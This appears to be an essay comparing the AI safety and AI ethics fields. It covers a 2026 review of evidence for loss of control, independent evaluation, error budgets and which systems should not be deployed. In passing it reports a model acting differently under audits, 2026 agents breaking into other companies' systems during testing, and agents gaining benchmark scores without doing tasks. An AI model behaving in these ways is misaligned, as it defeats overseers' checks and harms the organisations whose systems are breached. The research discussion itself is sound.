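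Safety researchers have applied the same scrutiny to the evidence for their own fears. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. Half of the six researchers list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. Three of the team rated each study on whether it measured the right property, covered all of it, and produced results that would hold outside the laboratory.

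They judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event. They gave this rating to both strategic deception and reward hacking. The evidence on whether systems could copy themselves without help was contradictory. The evidence leaned against models having situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what they are and what situation they are in. No study received a high rating for realism.

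The verdict is credible partly because it went against the team's likely sympathies. The team also chose studies partly for their influence, which would favour striking results, yet still found the evidence weak. But it covered only models released up to mid-2025. Anthropic has since found that Mythos 5.2 often treats the company's audits as tests in ways that affect its choices, so the verdict on situational awareness is probably out of date.

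Researchers may have no responsible way to get better evidence about the most dangerous properties, since nobody should release a system to find out whether it can spread. The break-ins of 2026 accidentally provided some of the realistic evidence that had been missing.

### Developers as judges of their own systems

Chehbouni and colleagues want the field to stop relying on "interested companies" to evaluate products they hope to sell, and Uuk and colleagues want governments to support independent evaluators. In the safety literature that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed, 13 of the 38 bridging papers discussed public oversight. Only one of the 21 bridging papers from ethics did, compared with seven of the 26 confrontational ethics papers. So some ethics researchers were attacking the safety field while making a point that safety researchers share.

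The two sides agree less about who should judge instead. Safety researchers often look to technical evaluators such as METR. Ethics researchers also want the people a system affects to have a say, though Kroll and colleagues warn that consulting them can become an empty gesture. They cite a study of the American AI industry, which found that companies usually consulted outsiders late, mainly about commercial matters, and rarely included affected people who were not users.

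An outside judge also needs the power to delay a product. Kroll and colleagues ask what use a bias test or security audit is if executives release products that fail it. They point to the "error budget" that large technology companies use to keep websites running. Managers decide in advance how much failure to tolerate, and engineers can hold back new features once a service exceeds that limit. Executives can overrule the engineers, but doing so has consequences, and they have to explain why afterwards.

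Error budgets work because a company loses money when its own website goes down. It may lose nothing when a biased score harms a stranger, so Kroll and colleagues think regulation must sometimes supply the incentive to prevent such harm. Someone worried about catastrophe could argue for the same regulation.

### Systems that should not be deployed

Both sides say that some AI systems should not be used, but they usually have different systems in mind. An ethics researcher may want to withdraw a court's risk score because no valid measure of crime exists, while an alignment researcher may want to stop the training of a model so capable that nobody could control it, and each could reject the other's proposal.

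This agreement is easy to overstate. Roytburg and Miller cite "broad support for the 2023 research moratorium" as evidence that the communities share a critique of unrestrained development. But Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors publicly criticised the letter that called for the moratorium, although they backed some of its recommendations.

The two sides come closest to agreeing about general-purpose AI in safety-critical work. Dobbe would often keep it out because nobody can specify or inspect it well enough. People who fear loss of control would keep it out because an agent in charge of a power grid could do enormous damage. Both would be satisfied by a rule requiring grid operators to use simpler software unless they could make a strong case for something else. That rule would not determine what AI companies may build in their own laboratories, and the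 agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 were still being tested when they did so.

### What accepting proxy failure commits a person to

The argument for catastrophe starts from the premise that proxies fail, but it also depends on what AI systems will be able to do and whether people will correct them in time. More examples of bad proxies cannot settle those two questions.

Under the shared view, people must judge welcome and unwelcome results by the same standard. A sceptic who dismisses an experiment on deception because its setting was artificial cannot then be reassured by an equally artificial test that found no deception. Uuk and colleagues follow this rule when they call the evidence weak without concluding that the risk is low. They say that the theoretical arguments for the risk still stand.

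People who expect a catastrophe must also be careful with high capability scores, since an agent can earn some of them without doing the task. The index of freelance projects is better evidence, because clients had paid for that work. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks like these.

Someone can also accept more than the opening premise and still reject the conclusion. Kroll and colleagues believe that organisations ignore known hazards until disaster strikes, which supports the claim that people may correct AI systems too late. They reject speculation about future inventions because it distracts from how real systems fail. But no one can tell from the disasters they study whether an AI failure could cause human extinction, because humanity survived all of them.
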